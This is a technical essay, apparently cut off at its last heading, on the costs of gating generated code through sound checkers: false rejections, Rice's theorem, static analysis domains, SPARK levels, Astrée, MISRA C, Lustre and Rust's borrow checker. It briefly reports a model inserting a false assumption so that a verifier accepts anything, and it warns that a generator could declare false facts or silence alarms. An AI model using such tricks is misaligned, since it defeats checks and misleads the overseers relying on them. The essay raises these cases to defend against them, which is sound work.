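# The cost of making generated code checkable: false rejections, proof overhead and restricted languages

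## Why a sound checker rejects correct programs

A program checker examines the text of a program and either accepts or rejects it. Acceptance should guarantee some stated property, such as that the program never reads outside an array or always returns a sorted list. Strict type systems are checkers, as are static analysers, which estimate the values a program can compute without running it, and program verifiers, which try to prove that a program meets a written specification. All of these tools reject some correct programs. These rejections matter more now that language models write so much code, because a project can place a checker between an untrusted generator and the product and use only the code that passes.

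That arrangement is checker-gated generation. It is appealing because nobody has to trust the author of the code, whether that is a language model, a conventional code generator or a person. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model can safely invent nonsense when it writes proofs, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The Linux kernel has applied the same idea since 2014, running small programs supplied by users only after a built-in verifier has checked them, as Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024) describe in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*.

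Recent projects have used AI agents to write proofs for whole bodies of software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an agent that wrote the proofs for two cryptographic libraries without changing their executable code. The project accepted a run only if the entire library passed Verus, a verifier for Rust, against contracts people had written beforehand. In Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

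Even a checker with no defects rejects some correct programs, and a checker can also have defects. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers and in five solvers, the programs a verifier uses to check logical formulas automatically. One of these solvers was z3, which Verus uses. Code generators also find loopholes. In a case Philipp cites, a model learned to insert an instruction to assume a false statement, from which a verifier can derive anything. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) therefore recommends a proof-checking kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Safety standards also set requirements for such tools, called tool qualification.

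### Soundness and completeness

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and an assertion about it, always terminates, and answers either "true" or "don't know". Two implications describe how good the answers are:

- Soundness: if the verifier accepts the program, the program has the property.
- Completeness: if the program has the property, the verifier accepts it.

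A checker can be sound by rejecting every program, or complete by accepting every program, but it is difficult to build one that is both sound and complete.

A false rejection, which users of static analysers call a false alarm, is the refusal of a program that has the property being checked. A refusal by a sound but incomplete checker is best described as "don't know", since it leaves open whether the program is faulty. A false rejection takes up somebody's time, while a false acceptance puts a fault into the product. This difference is why Philipp could give up completeness as a goal. Refusing a correct certificate reduces coverage but leaves soundness intact.

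### Rice's theorem

Engineering cannot eliminate false rejections entirely. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Properties of behaviour exclude facts about a program's text, such as having fewer than 500 lines, which are easy to check.

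The proof reduces the matter to the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm answers it in every case. Suppose now that a checker C always terminates and is both sound and complete for the property "never reads outside an array". Take any program A and any input n, and build a new program T with two steps:

1. T simulates A on input n, using an interpreter whose own array reads are all safe.
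2. T reads element 5 of an array that has one element.

If A halts on n, T makes the illegal read. If A runs forever, T never reaches that read, so T has the property. C therefore accepts T exactly when A runs forever on n, and we could solve the halting problem by building T and submitting it to C. Since the halting problem is undecidable, C cannot exist.

The same argument works for non-trivial properties that don't involve arrays. T simulates A and then behaves as some program B. If a program that loops forever on every input has the property, B can be any program that lacks it. Otherwise, B can be any program that has it. Such a B exists because the property is non-trivial.

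The theorem is weaker than it may sound, though. Cousot and colleagues show that anyone can improve a sound verifier that wrongly refuses a particular program: add that program and that assertion to a list of exceptions, and the new verifier is still sound and still terminates. There is thus no best sound checker, and no single correct program lies beyond all of them. Rice's theorem says that every sound checker fails somewhere. It gives no hint of how often, or of whether anyone would want to write the programs on which it fails. (Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state, but the number of states is usually far too large.)

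### A harmless program that interval analysis refuses

Ordinary false rejections have a more mundane cause than the halting problem: the checker has thrown away information to save time. Interval analysis, one of the simplest static analyses, keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each variable and nothing else. Consider this fragment, where the array `a` has one element, `a[0]`:

```
x := input        (between 0 and 10)
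y := x
i := x - y
read a[i]
```

The analysis records that x lies in [0, 10] and, after the second line, that y does too. It does not record that y equals x, because an interval describes only one variable. For the third line, it must therefore allow for the smallest x with the largest y, and the reverse, so it computes the range of i as [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10]. Only index 0 is legal, so the analysis rejects the program, although i is 0 in every run.

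An analysis that tracks relations between variables can avoid this rejection. The octagon domain, which Miné introduced in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is a constant. After `y := x`, it stores x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0. An analyser that uses these constraints to bound x − y finds that i is exactly 0 and accepts the program.

The extra precision requires more time and memory. With n variables, interval analysis takes time and memory proportional to n, whereas octagon analysis takes memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³. Octagon analysis therefore takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many variables. Polyhedra, which allow linear constraints over any number of variables, are even more precise, but Miné reports that their memory use is exponential in practice. In large programs, even octagons take too much time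 and memory to apply to all variables together, so the analyser in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* applies them to small packs of variables selected in advance.

A richer domain is not always worth the extra computation, either. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) measured a mean precision of 77.2% for octagons and 76.6% after removing the constraints on sums of two variables. Most of the precision came from the plain interval constraints. Still, a particular program may need a sum constraint. Miné gives the example of a random walk that counts its hits in an array indexed from −m to m, where m is unknown to the analysis. Proving the program safe requires −a − m ≤ 0, a constraint on the sum of the position a and the bound m.

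Sometimes an analysis fails to find a necessary fact even though it can express it. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes an index that starts at 0, goes up by one at a time and returns to 0 once it passes 42. The true range, [0, 42], is an interval, but interval analysis doesn't find it. The analysis computes [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and soon jumps to [0, ∞) to be sure of finishing. This step, called widening, loses the upper bound. If the programmer gives the analysis less information, declaring only that the index starts somewhere between 0 and 42, it finds the true range at once, which surprises users.

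### The false-rejection rate depends on who writes the code

The false-rejection rate for a collection of programs is the share of correct programs that the checker rejects. Suppose a generator makes 100 attempts, 80 of them correct, and a sound checker accepts 60. The checker rejects 20 of the 80 correct programs, so the false-rejection rate is 25% and the acceptance rate is 60%. If a second generator produced 100 correct programs in 100 attempts, but in a style that suited the checker less well, and the checker again accepted 60, the acceptance rate would still be 60% but the false-rejection rate would be 40%. The acceptance rate is much easier to measure because nobody has to find out which rejected programs were correct, but it combines the generator's errors with the checker's false rejections.

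A checker has no fixed rate of false rejections, because whether it accepts a correct program depends on how the program is written. *Abstract Extensionality*, by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, compares two loops that both start with x at 10. The first subtracts 1 while x is greater than 0, and the second subtracts 2 while x is greater than 1. Both end with x at 0. Interval analysis proves this for the first loop, but for the second it proves only that x ends in [0, 1]. If the next line reads element x of a one-element array, the checker accepts the first program but rejects the second, even though they are equivalent.

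They also prove that, for a wide class of analyses, an algorithm can turn any program into an equivalent one that causes false alarms. But for infinitely many analyses, no algorithm can rewrite every program that causes false alarms into an equivalent one on which the analysis is exact.

However, a generator needs only one acceptable program for each task. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, in *Analyzing Program Analyses*, call the set of programs on which an analysis loses no precision its completeness class, and a generator tuned to a checker can aim for that set. Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis*, prove that monotone programs, roughly those whose output never falls as the input grows, admit an exact analysis for certain inputs and certain domains at least as precise as intervals. In the array example, the generator could write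 `i := 0`. It could also test that i equals 0 before the read, which adds a comparison at run time but satisfies interval analysis whatever code came before. A false-rejection rate measured on old human-written code may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for a generator that has learned which programs the checker accepts.

### Losing a program and losing a function

Rejecting a program matters little if the checker accepts another program that computes the same function. An array-bounds checker that takes explicit tests into account will always accept a version with a bounds test before every read. These tests never fail in a correct program, so adding them does not change its results.

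For termination, by contrast, rewriting a rejected program doesn't always help, because some functions that can be computed by an always-halting program have no program the checker accepts. Suppose a sound checker accepts only programs that halt on every input. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the accepted programs that map numbers to numbers, and define f(n) as pₙ(n) + 1. Computing f always halts, because every pₙ does. But f differs from each pₙ at the input n, so no accepted program computes it.

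A checker can also reject every program for a function because it describes the inputs too coarsely. In an example from Carpenter and Giacobazzi's *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), the input is always 0 or 10, and the program outputs 100 on input 7 and otherwise runs forever, so it never outputs 100 on the inputs that occur. But the smallest interval containing 0 and 10 also contains 7, so a sound analysis that starts from that interval must allow for an output of 100, however the programmer writes the function. Carpenter and Giacobazzi's repair suppresses that output. This changes the function only at an input that never occurs, and an engineer would often accept the change.

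They also prove, more generally, that no algorithm can list exactly the programs on which such an analysis is exact for a given set of inputs. However, there is a decidable set of programs that includes at least one for every function that the exactly analyzed programs compute. A checker that accepted only programs in that set would reject a great many good programs, but it would still accept at least one for each of those functions.

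### Three remedies and what they cost

One way to reduce false rejections is to restrict the language so that the hard cases cannot arise. For example, a language might allow array access only through loops over the array's length, which would make the array example impossible to write.

Annotations supply the missing fact without changing the language. The author asserts, for example, that x equals y or that an index stays between 0 and 42 throughout a loop, and the verifier checks the claim before using it. This helps because checking a claim is easier than discovering one. Cousot and colleagues show that an algorithm can turn any analyser, which finds assertions, into an equally powerful verifier, which checks them, but that no general method does the reverse when there are infinitely many assertions.

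A certificate goes further and gives the evidence step by step, so the checker only has to confirm each step, with little or no searching. Philipp illustrates this with four logical clauses that cannot all be true: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The certificate's first step derives x and names the first two clauses as justification. The second step derives a contradiction from x and the other two clauses.

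Certificates do not avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem either. Suppose every program that stays within its array bounds had a certificate in some sound proof system. Searching through all possible certificates while running the program on all possible inputs would eventually find either a certificate or an out-of-bounds access. This would decide whether any given program stays within its bounds, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. So some correct programs have no certificate in the system, though a generator that writes a program and its proof together has little reason to produce such a program.

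Each remedy moves the cost somewhere else. Checking overhead is the total that a project pays to make its code checkable, and it has six components:

| Component | In the array example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text | The assertion that x equals y | Lines of annotation and proof per line of executable code |
| Extra attempts | A refused `x - y`, then an accepted `0` | Attempts per accepted program |
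| Computing | Octagons in place of intervals | Processor time, plus the generator's own usage |
| Lost expressiveness | A language without computed indices | Functions or libraries that become unavailable |
| Slower code | A test before each read | Running time and memory |
| Unaccepted work | A task on which no attempt passes | Share of tasks that return to people |

Several of these costs recur whenever the code or the tools change. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that proofs relying on heuristic solvers often break after a solver update, or after a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning.

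## Choosing the property to be proved

Anyone who sets up a gate must first decide how much the checker has to prove. It might prove only that a program never reads a variable before giving it a value, or it might prove that the program computes exactly what a formal specification prescribes. A stronger property excludes more faults but requires more annotation. It also tends to leave people with more proof obligations (the formulas that must be proved before the checker accepts a program) that the tool cannot prove by itself.

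### SPARK's five guarantee levels

SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language with its own verifier. AdaCore, which supplies the tools, and the electronics company Thales have published a scale of five assurance levels for SPARK, each of which includes the guarantees of the levels below it. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder Practical Formal Verification for Reliable Software* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues) describes the levels and the trials at Thales they are based on.

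| Level | What the checker establishes | What the author must write | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's language rules | Code without the excluded features | All questions of behaviour |
| Bronze | Correct initialisation and data flow | Contracts on the use of global data and on which outputs depend on which inputs | Overflows, bad indices, wrong results |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | Preconditions and number ranges | Wrong results |
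| Gold | Chosen key properties | Postconditions, loop invariants, intermediate assertions | Properties nobody chose |
| Platinum | Functional correctness | A complete specification | Mistakes in the specification |

For a function that returns the largest element of an array, the verifier at Bronze checks that the function sets its result before using it. At Silver, it also checks that every index stays inside the array. If the function begins by reading the first element, the programmer must add a precondition that the array isn't empty. A Gold property might be that no element exceeds the result. Proving this requires a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that no element examined so far exceeds the current maximum. But a function that always returned the largest possible integer would also satisfy the Gold property, so Platinum also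 requires the result to be an element of the array.

A programmer can sometimes prove a safety property at a lower assurance level by choosing types well. Jean (2025), in *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, models a syringe driver that allows at most 22 ml in a 30 ml syringe. If the programmer declares a volume type with a maximum of 22 ml, any larger value causes a run-time error, so a Silver proof covers the medical limit without a postcondition.

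The effort at Thales depended on the code as much as on the level. In a control project of 70,000 lines, engineers picked out 7,000 lines that defined the main state machines. They reached Silver in less than a person-day and wrote contracts for the safety properties in less than another. The proofs then succeeded automatically, without loop invariants. For a numerical routine of fewer than ten lines, an experienced engineer set up tests in under an hour but needed about ten times as long to write contracts. One of the contracts was as long and complex as the code, and Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical computations.

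Another trial involved a conventional code generator that Thales had trusted for fifteen years. Proving one property about buffer overflows took two person-days, on top of the work for the lower levels, and removed a hard-to-trigger weakness that regression tests had missed.

Some code stays unproved even after this work. In a cryptographic library at Thales, the tools proved 90% of the code automatically. Many of the failed proofs came from weak preconditions or postconditions on routines called inside loops. Dross and colleagues suggest peer review for the parts that remain unproved, provided they are clearly identified.

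Altran UK, whose predecessor companies developed SPARK, aims for Silver by default, whatever the required integrity of the software, though it may settle for Bronze for the least critical software. It considers Gold where a property is easy to prove but hard to test, such as a lift never moving with its doors open, and it rarely attempts Platinum outside the two highest integrity levels. One program can mix levels. In a system called SHOLIS, the most critical parts reached Platinum and less critical functions reached Silver, while data-flow contracts kept the parts from interfering with each other. Altran is also trying a combination that takes less work, in which it proves Silver, then compiles the functional contracts into run-time checks and tests them on random inputs.

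### How Astrée reached zero alarms

A tool that targets one property in a narrow family of programs can leave nothing unproved. Astrée is a static analyser for C that researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001 for Airbus. It proves that a program has no run-time errors, which is roughly SPARK's Silver level. Users don't have to write a formal specification, because the C standard and the project's coding rules define what counts as an error.

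Astrée's target programs control aircraft. A conventional generator produces most of their code from block diagrams, and each program repeatedly reads its inputs, computes and writes its outputs, and waits for the next clock tick. Astrée's developers started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat practically every alarm as false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost information, fixed the cause and ran the analysis again. If the existing abstract domains could express the missing fact, they adjusted the widening or the treatment of an operation. Otherwise they had to add a domain, that is, a new kind of fact for the analysis to track. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* reports that one fix typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because imprecision in one value spreads to the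 values computed from it.

The domains correspond to particular features of the code:

- Counters of external events seemed able to overflow. The clock domain relates each counter to the number of clock ticks, which the length of a flight limits. At one tick every 10 milliseconds, ten hours amount to 3.6 million ticks, far too few to overflow a 32-bit counter.
- The generated code often stored the result of a test for later, as in `B := (X = 0)` followed by `if not B then Y := 1/X`. If X is a whole number from 0 to 10, interval analysis loses the link between B and X and warns of a division by zero. A decision tree keeps a separate interval for each value of B, so X lies in [1, 10] when B is false.
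- Rate limiters, which stop an output from changing too quickly, required relations between variables, and octagons supplied them.

Digital filters needed a domain of their own. A second-order filter computes its next output from its last two outputs, X and Y, and an input term t:

X′ = aX − bY + t

*The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, describes a filter whose next output is approximately 1.4708X − 0.5522Y + t, where X and Y are the two previous outputs and t is the input. Suppose t stays between −1 and 1. If the analysis records only that X and Y lie in [−M, M], it must allow the next output to reach 1.4708M + 0.5522M + 1, which is more than 2M. The interval more than doubles on every pass, and the analysis ends with a false overflow alarm.

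An ellipse gives a bound that holds. Let Q = X² − aXY + bY². When t is 0, replacing (X, Y) with the next pair (X′, X) multiplies Q by exactly b, so it multiplies √Q by √b ≈ 0.743. An input term of size at most 1 adds at most 1 to √Q. If √Q starts at or below 1/(1 − √b) ≈ 3.89, it never exceeds that value, since 0.743 × 3.89 + 1 ≈ 3.89. Inside this ellipse, the output is at most about 27 in size. The argument works whenever 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and Astrée's ellipsoid domain adds an allowance for rounding errors.

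The team's first analyser, which used intervals and the clock domain, produced 1,200 false alarms on a 132,000-line program. Adding octagons, ellipsoids, decision trees and better widening reduced the count to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the first proof without alarms came in November 2003, for the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. Cousot and colleagues then reported zero false alarms on three programs of up to 400,000 lines. In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris later described how they had removed the alarms from another program themselves.

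| Analysis | Lines of C | Alarms | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting analyser | 132,000 | 1,200 | Not reported |
| Refined analyser, 2003 | 132,000 | 11 (3 on some versions) | 1 h 40 min |
| A340 software, November 2003 | 132,000 | 0 | 1 h 20 min |
| Three programs, 2005 | 70,000 | 0 | 46 min |
| | 226,000 | 0 | 3 h 57 min |
| | 400,000 | 0 | 11 h 48 min |
| Airbus engineers, 2007 | 200,000 | 467, then 327, 11 and 0 | About 6 h |

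These run times were possible because Astrée applied its computationally demanding domains selectively. On the 2003 program it created 2,600 octagons with about four variables each, but only 400 improved the result. Reusing a list of the helpful octagons from an earlier run cut the analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. Decision trees also needed a limit, because groups of up to 36 Boolean variables made the analysis very slow. Groups of three were fast and precise enough.

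The Airbus engineers' first run raised 467 alarms. They traced some to a common macro, for which Astrée computed an output range about 200 times as wide as the input range. No existing setting could fix this, so the ENS team added an option to widen intervals less often, and 327 alarms remained.

Many of these came from an interpolation function that divides by the difference between neighbouring table entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbours always differed by more than 1, but the analysis merged all positions in the table, so the computed range of the difference included zero. The engineers added a directive to analyse each position separately, which reduced the count to 11.

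At least one of the 11 alarms was genuine. The code checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 and then divided by their sum, but a register can change between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris report that the number of alarms reached zero, though they don't describe how each of the last alarms disappeared.

The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. It lists Airbus as a user for several aircraft series, including the A380, and reports automotive use. In 2008, an analysis with Astrée proved that a C version of the docking software for Jules Verne, a European cargo spacecraft, had no run-time errors.

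### Why other programs raise more alarms

According to Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2009), in *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?*, Astrée's precision took four to five people about seven years to develop, or roughly 30 person-years. They expect the tool to be imprecise outside its family of programs. Programs in that family have blocks of a few statements with at most two nested loops, and they don't use recursion, dynamic memory allocation or concurrency.

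Even similar programs can need more specialist work. Delmas and Souyris also analysed an avionics program that reformats messages according to constant tables. They added directives to remove one false alarm, but it disappeared only after the ENS team changed how the interval and octagon domains exchange information. For concurrent avionics software, the researchers built a successor, AstréeA. ANR's *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but with many alarms. Changing an alarm-free program can also bring alarms back, and Delmas and Souyris conclude that the supplier must be ready to adapt the analyser.

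General-purpose analysers start with far more alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* reported in 2003 that they typically left 5 to 15% of run-time checks unproved. The program in that study had on the order of 100,000 operations that might fail, so these rates would produce 5,000 to 15,000 alarms, compared with 11 for the specialised tool. The paper estimates that reviewing the alarms from a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. The gap was still large in 2026, when *Analyzing the Analyzers* reported a mean precision of 77% for octagons, far below what a project needs for zero alarms.

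Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Some give the share of checks left unproved, others the share of lines with an alarm, and others the share of alarms that are false. If all of Astrée's last 11 alarms in 2003 were false, its false-alarm rate was 100% by the last measure, even though it left only about 0.01% of checks unproved. For a gate, the unproved share is more useful because it determines how much work is left for people. Rates for bug finders are also a poor guide because, as *Combination of Abstractions in Astrée* points out, a bug finder can skip code it cannot analyse properly, whereas a sound verifier has to allow for everything that code might do.

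Astrée's developers had to fit the analyser to the code, because Airbus's production process ruled out any change to the code generator or its libraries. The generator's output was repetitive, so one repair to the analyser could remove many alarms. Such repairs would probably help less with a language model that solves the same problem differently each time. However, a project can tune the model to the checker, which is likely to take much less work than the 30 person-years an analyser can require.

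### Choosing by the unproved remainder

A sensible rule is to choose the strongest property that leaves no more unproved checks than the project has time to handle by hand. If a program has 100,000 run-time checks, the tool leaves 5% unproved and each of those takes an hour to review, the review will take 5,000 hours, or about three person-years. Eleven alarms would take about two working weeks, even at a day each. For Gold and Platinum, the estimate must also include the time spent writing and reviewing contracts.

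A trial on representative code gives better estimates than published averages. Thales's experience suggests starting with the lowest levels and working upwards. The choice can differ between modules. A project might require Silver everywhere, prove Gold properties for its state machines and test its numerical routines against their contracts.

The budget has to cover reviewing every alarm, because one genuine error can hide others. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that writes to element i of a four-element array, where i can be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée raises an alarm at the write, then continues its analysis assuming that i is at most 3. If i is larger when the program runs, the write could set another variable to zero and cause a later division by zero that Astrée does not warn about. A project that leaves the first alarm unreviewed therefore cannot rely on the absence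 of later alarms.

The project must also decide who may write the annotations and set the options that guide the analysis. An untrusted generator can safely request that table positions be analysed separately, since a bad request can only slow the analysis or make it less precise. But Astrée also accepts declared facts, such as the range of a sensor, without proof. People should write or review these, and they should also control any option that silences an alarm. Otherwise, a generator could make the remainder look manageable by declaring false facts or silencing alarms.

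## Restricting the programming language

The programs that Astrée analysed without alarms had no recursion, dynamic memory allocation or concurrency. Flight control software rarely needs these features, but a project can also ban them. A verifiable subset is the part of a programming language that a given checker can analyse. The checker rejects any program that uses features outside the subset, even a correct one, but the remaining programs are easier to analyse.

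### What SPARK bans

SPARK removes the features of Ada that make proofs difficult. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* gives a reason for each ban:

| SPARK forbids | What the checker gains | What programmers do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Aliasing, where a change made through one name alters the value of another | Assigning to one variable leaves all others unchanged | Copy data or reorganise calls |
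| Side effects in ordinary functions | Functions behave like mathematical functions, so contracts can use them | Write a procedure, or mark the function and call it only on the right of an assignment |
| Backward `goto` | Every loop is visible and can carry an invariant | Write an ordinary loop |
| Ordinary functions that may run forever | Less risk that a function's contract introduces a contradiction | Ensure termination or mark the function |
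| Types for which the compiler inserts hidden calls | All the calls to verify appear in the source | Write the calls explicitly |

Banning aliasing, where two pointers lead to the same cell, can save a lot of proof work. Suppose a procedure reads the number that pointer p leads to, adds one and stores the result where pointer q leads. Its postcondition is that q's number exceeds p's by one. If both pointers lead to the same cell, which holds 5, the cell ends up holding 6 and the postcondition is false. A verifier that allows aliasing therefore needs a precondition that p and q differ. With ten pointers, there are 45 pairs to consider.

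*Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK* (Jaloyan, Moy and Paskevich, 2018) reports that such annotations are acceptable for small functions with simple pointers but quickly become overwhelming for data structures with many pointers. Automatic provers also struggle with the extra conditions. For these reasons, SPARK had no pointers before this work.

Their solution gives each pointer a permission at each point in the program: read and write, read only, write only, or none. After the assignment `Y := X`, Y has full access to the memory and X has lost it. The verifier can then treat a pointer as a record with one field, which makes the postcondition above easy to prove. A pointer can also lend its access to a local variable until the end of that variable's scope. Several pointers may share memory that none of them changes.

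These rules still exclude harmless programs. In an example from AdaCore, a program copies pointer X to Y and then reads the number X points to. The memory is valid, so the read would succeed in ordinary Ada, but SPARK rejects it. A doubly linked list is a bigger loss, because two neighbours point to each node and only one pointer may have write access. Programmers can store the nodes in an array and use indices as links, but then they have to prove that the indices are in range.

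Sometimes a project can replace a ban with annotations. By default, SPARK requires a procedure to initialise every part of its outputs, which a fast data-flow analysis can check. A programmer can lift this rule for a particular object, but must then write contracts that describe which parts have values, and the verifier must prove them.

SPARK's subset of Ada has grown as the tools have improved. GCC's *SPARK_05* describes the 2005 rules, under which a subprogram could not call itself. An ISO/IEC (2010) draft lists overloading, the use of one name for several operations, among SPARK's banned features. AdaCore's *Overview of SPARK Language* now lists overloading, pointers and concurrent tasks as part of the language. Tasks must still follow one of two restricted profiles because, according to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, full support for tasks or pointers would make verification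 infeasible. Code that needs a banned feature can stay in ordinary Ada, but people must then check it by other means.

### MISRA C and undecidable rules

MISRA C is a set of coding rules that began in the British motor industry. Its 2012 edition labels each rule decidable or undecidable. A tool can always determine whether a program complies with a decidable rule. Undecidable rules depend on what happens when the program runs, so by Rice's theorem every tool must miss some violations or raise some false alarms.

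The ban on the standard memory allocation functions is decidable, because a tool only has to look for their names. Following it removes the risk that the program runs out of heap memory during operation. The rule against reading a local variable before setting it is undecidable. For example, a function might set x if condition p holds and later read x if condition q holds. The function is correct if q is never true without p, but a sound tool must reject it unless it can prove that. Setting x to zero at its declaration makes the function pass the check with almost no overhead, but it can hide a mistake if zero is a wrong value.

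Even whether a C program obeys a ban on recursion is undecidable, because programs can call functions through pointers and a tool may not know which function a pointer leads to. The ban is valuable because it lets a tool calculate a limit for the stack by adding up the memory used by the longest chain of calls. Programmers can usually replace recursion with a loop and a fixed-size array, but they have to choose the array's size in advance.

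An automatic gate can enforce the decidable rules without reporting false violations, but a program that follows all of them can still write outside an array. For the undecidable rules, a clean report is little evidence that the code follows them unless the tool is sound for those rules. A sound tool will leave some code that it can't prove compliant, as with any other static analyser.

### Synchronous and total languages

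Lustre, a language for control software, is much more restrictive than SPARK or MISRA C. A Lustre program is a set of equations that the system evaluates once per clock tick. The filter from the previous section, with output `out` and input term `t`, takes one equation:

```
out = t + 1.4708 * (0.0 -> pre out)
        - 0.5522 * (0.0 -> pre (0.0 -> pre out));
```

`pre` gives a value from the previous tick, and `0.0 ->` supplies zero on the first tick, when there is no previous value. The equation needs two stored numbers, however long the aircraft flies. The compiler can count the uses of `pre` in a program and reserve all the memory before the program starts. Since the language has no recursion or unbounded loops, each tick takes a bounded number of operations, which makes it much easier to show that the program meets its deadlines. SCADE, a commercial tool with a qualified code generator,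 grew out of Lustre and allows loops only over arrays of fixed size.

The compiler must also find an order in which to evaluate the equations, and this check can reject correct programs:

```
x = if c then y else 0;
y = if c then 1 else x;
```

Suppose a Lustre program defines x as `if c then y else 0` and y as `if c then 1 else x`. Whether c is true or false, one variable is a constant and the other copies it, so the definitions are never circular. Lustre's usual check still rejects the program, because it uses only the names in each equation, and x and y appear in each other's. The programmer can define both variables as `if c then 1 else 0` instead. Programs that parse messages of unlimited length or build large data structures have no such easy rewrite, and projects usually write them in another language.

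Total languages allow recursion and growing data structures but require every function to terminate. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean need this for soundness. If Rocq accepted a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides to prove that 0 = 1, and from that prove any statement.

Rocq's basic termination check accepts a recursive function if each recursive call receives a smaller piece of the original argument, such as a list without its first element. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor fails this check because it replaces (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is zero, and a mod b isn't a piece of b in the required sense. The function's author can add a proof that a mod b is always less than b, or add a counter that decreases with each call. The counter avoids the proof, but the function must then include a case for running out of steps,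 which should never happen.

As the first section showed, a sound termination checker completely excludes some functions, but a safety project rarely needs them. Control software must run indefinitely, so a project can write one step of it as a terminating function and call that function from an endless loop in a small piece of trusted code.

### A safe Rust function that the compiler refuses

Rust applies ownership rules similar to SPARK's throughout a general-purpose language. The part of the compiler that enforces them, the borrow checker, allows either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number that can only read it. This function should return the entry for a key, inserting a zero first if there is none:

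```rust
fn entry_or_zero(table: &mut HashMap<u32, u32>, k: u32) -> &mut u32 {
    match table.get_mut(&k) {
        Some(found) => found,
        None => {
            table.insert(k, 0);
            table.get_mut(&k).unwrap()
        }
    }
}
```

The call to `get_mut` borrows the table and returns either a reference to the entry or nothing. If the entry exists, the function returns the reference, so the borrow has to last until the caller has finished with it. If the entry doesn't exist, there is no reference, so inserting a new entry is safe.

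The current borrow checker rejects the function because it calculates one duration for the borrow and applies it to both branches. *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly* (Huey, 2026) explains that returning the reference in one branch makes the checker treat the table as borrowed for the entire function. The insertion then looks like a second, conflicting use. Astrée raised false alarms for a similar reason when it merged all positions in a table. The borrow checker's planned successor, Polonius Alpha, accepts the function because it takes account of the path the program follows.

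Programmers can already avoid this rejection by testing whether the key exists before borrowing the entry, which requires another lookup, or by calling a library method that finds or inserts an entry in one operation. Other rejections are harder to avoid. The Rust Project's *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha* describes iterators whose items borrow from the iterator itself. The current checker rejects such iterators if they skip unwanted items, and the project considers this a gap in what Rust can express.

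Polonius has been in development since 2018. Its original version accepted more programs but was far too slow on some of them, so the developers designed a less precise version in 2023. This version, Polonius Alpha, still rejects some loops that walk along a linked list and advance only if a condition holds. The Rust Project was willing to accept 10–20% more compile time. Huey reports relatively few significant slowdowns in the 10,000 most downloaded packages, though the worst case found outside them took two to three times as long.

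Rust's nightly test builds have used the new checker by default since August 2026, partly to find out whether it wrongly accepts any unsafe programs. Huey expected a stable version by the end of the year. However, on 20 October releases.rs' *Rust Versions* showed no open request to stabilise it, and the Rust Blog (2026) announcement of Rust 1.100.0 on 12 November doesn't list it among the new features. The next stable release is due on 24 December, so in early December users of stable Rust still have to work around the rejection.

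### How often programmers leave the subset

Rust programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe`, which allows operations the compiler can't check, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function. *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* (Rust Foundation, 2024) found that, of about 127,000 packages with significant code, 19% used `unsafe` themselves and 34% directly called another package that did. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the keyword in fewer than 30% of libraries, but more than half relied on unsafe code somewhere in their chain of calls.

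These shares are an imperfect measure of how often the safe subset is too small. A package counts as unsafe even if only one line in thousands is `unsafe`, and the Rust Foundation found that most uses were calls to existing code in other languages. But a package that avoids `unsafe` through an awkward or slow workaround counts as safe. Judging by these figures, a project could probably forbid a generator from writing `unsafe` and still get most kinds of package, provided people review the libraries the generated code uses.

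*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for adding code to the Linux kernel. Rex allows only safe Rust in the added code and supplies a library that contains the necessary unsafe operations. It checks properties that are hard to prove in advance while the code runs. For example, it monitors stack use and uses a timer to stop code that runs too long. With this design, the kernel's users also have to trust the compiler.

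### The cost in running speed

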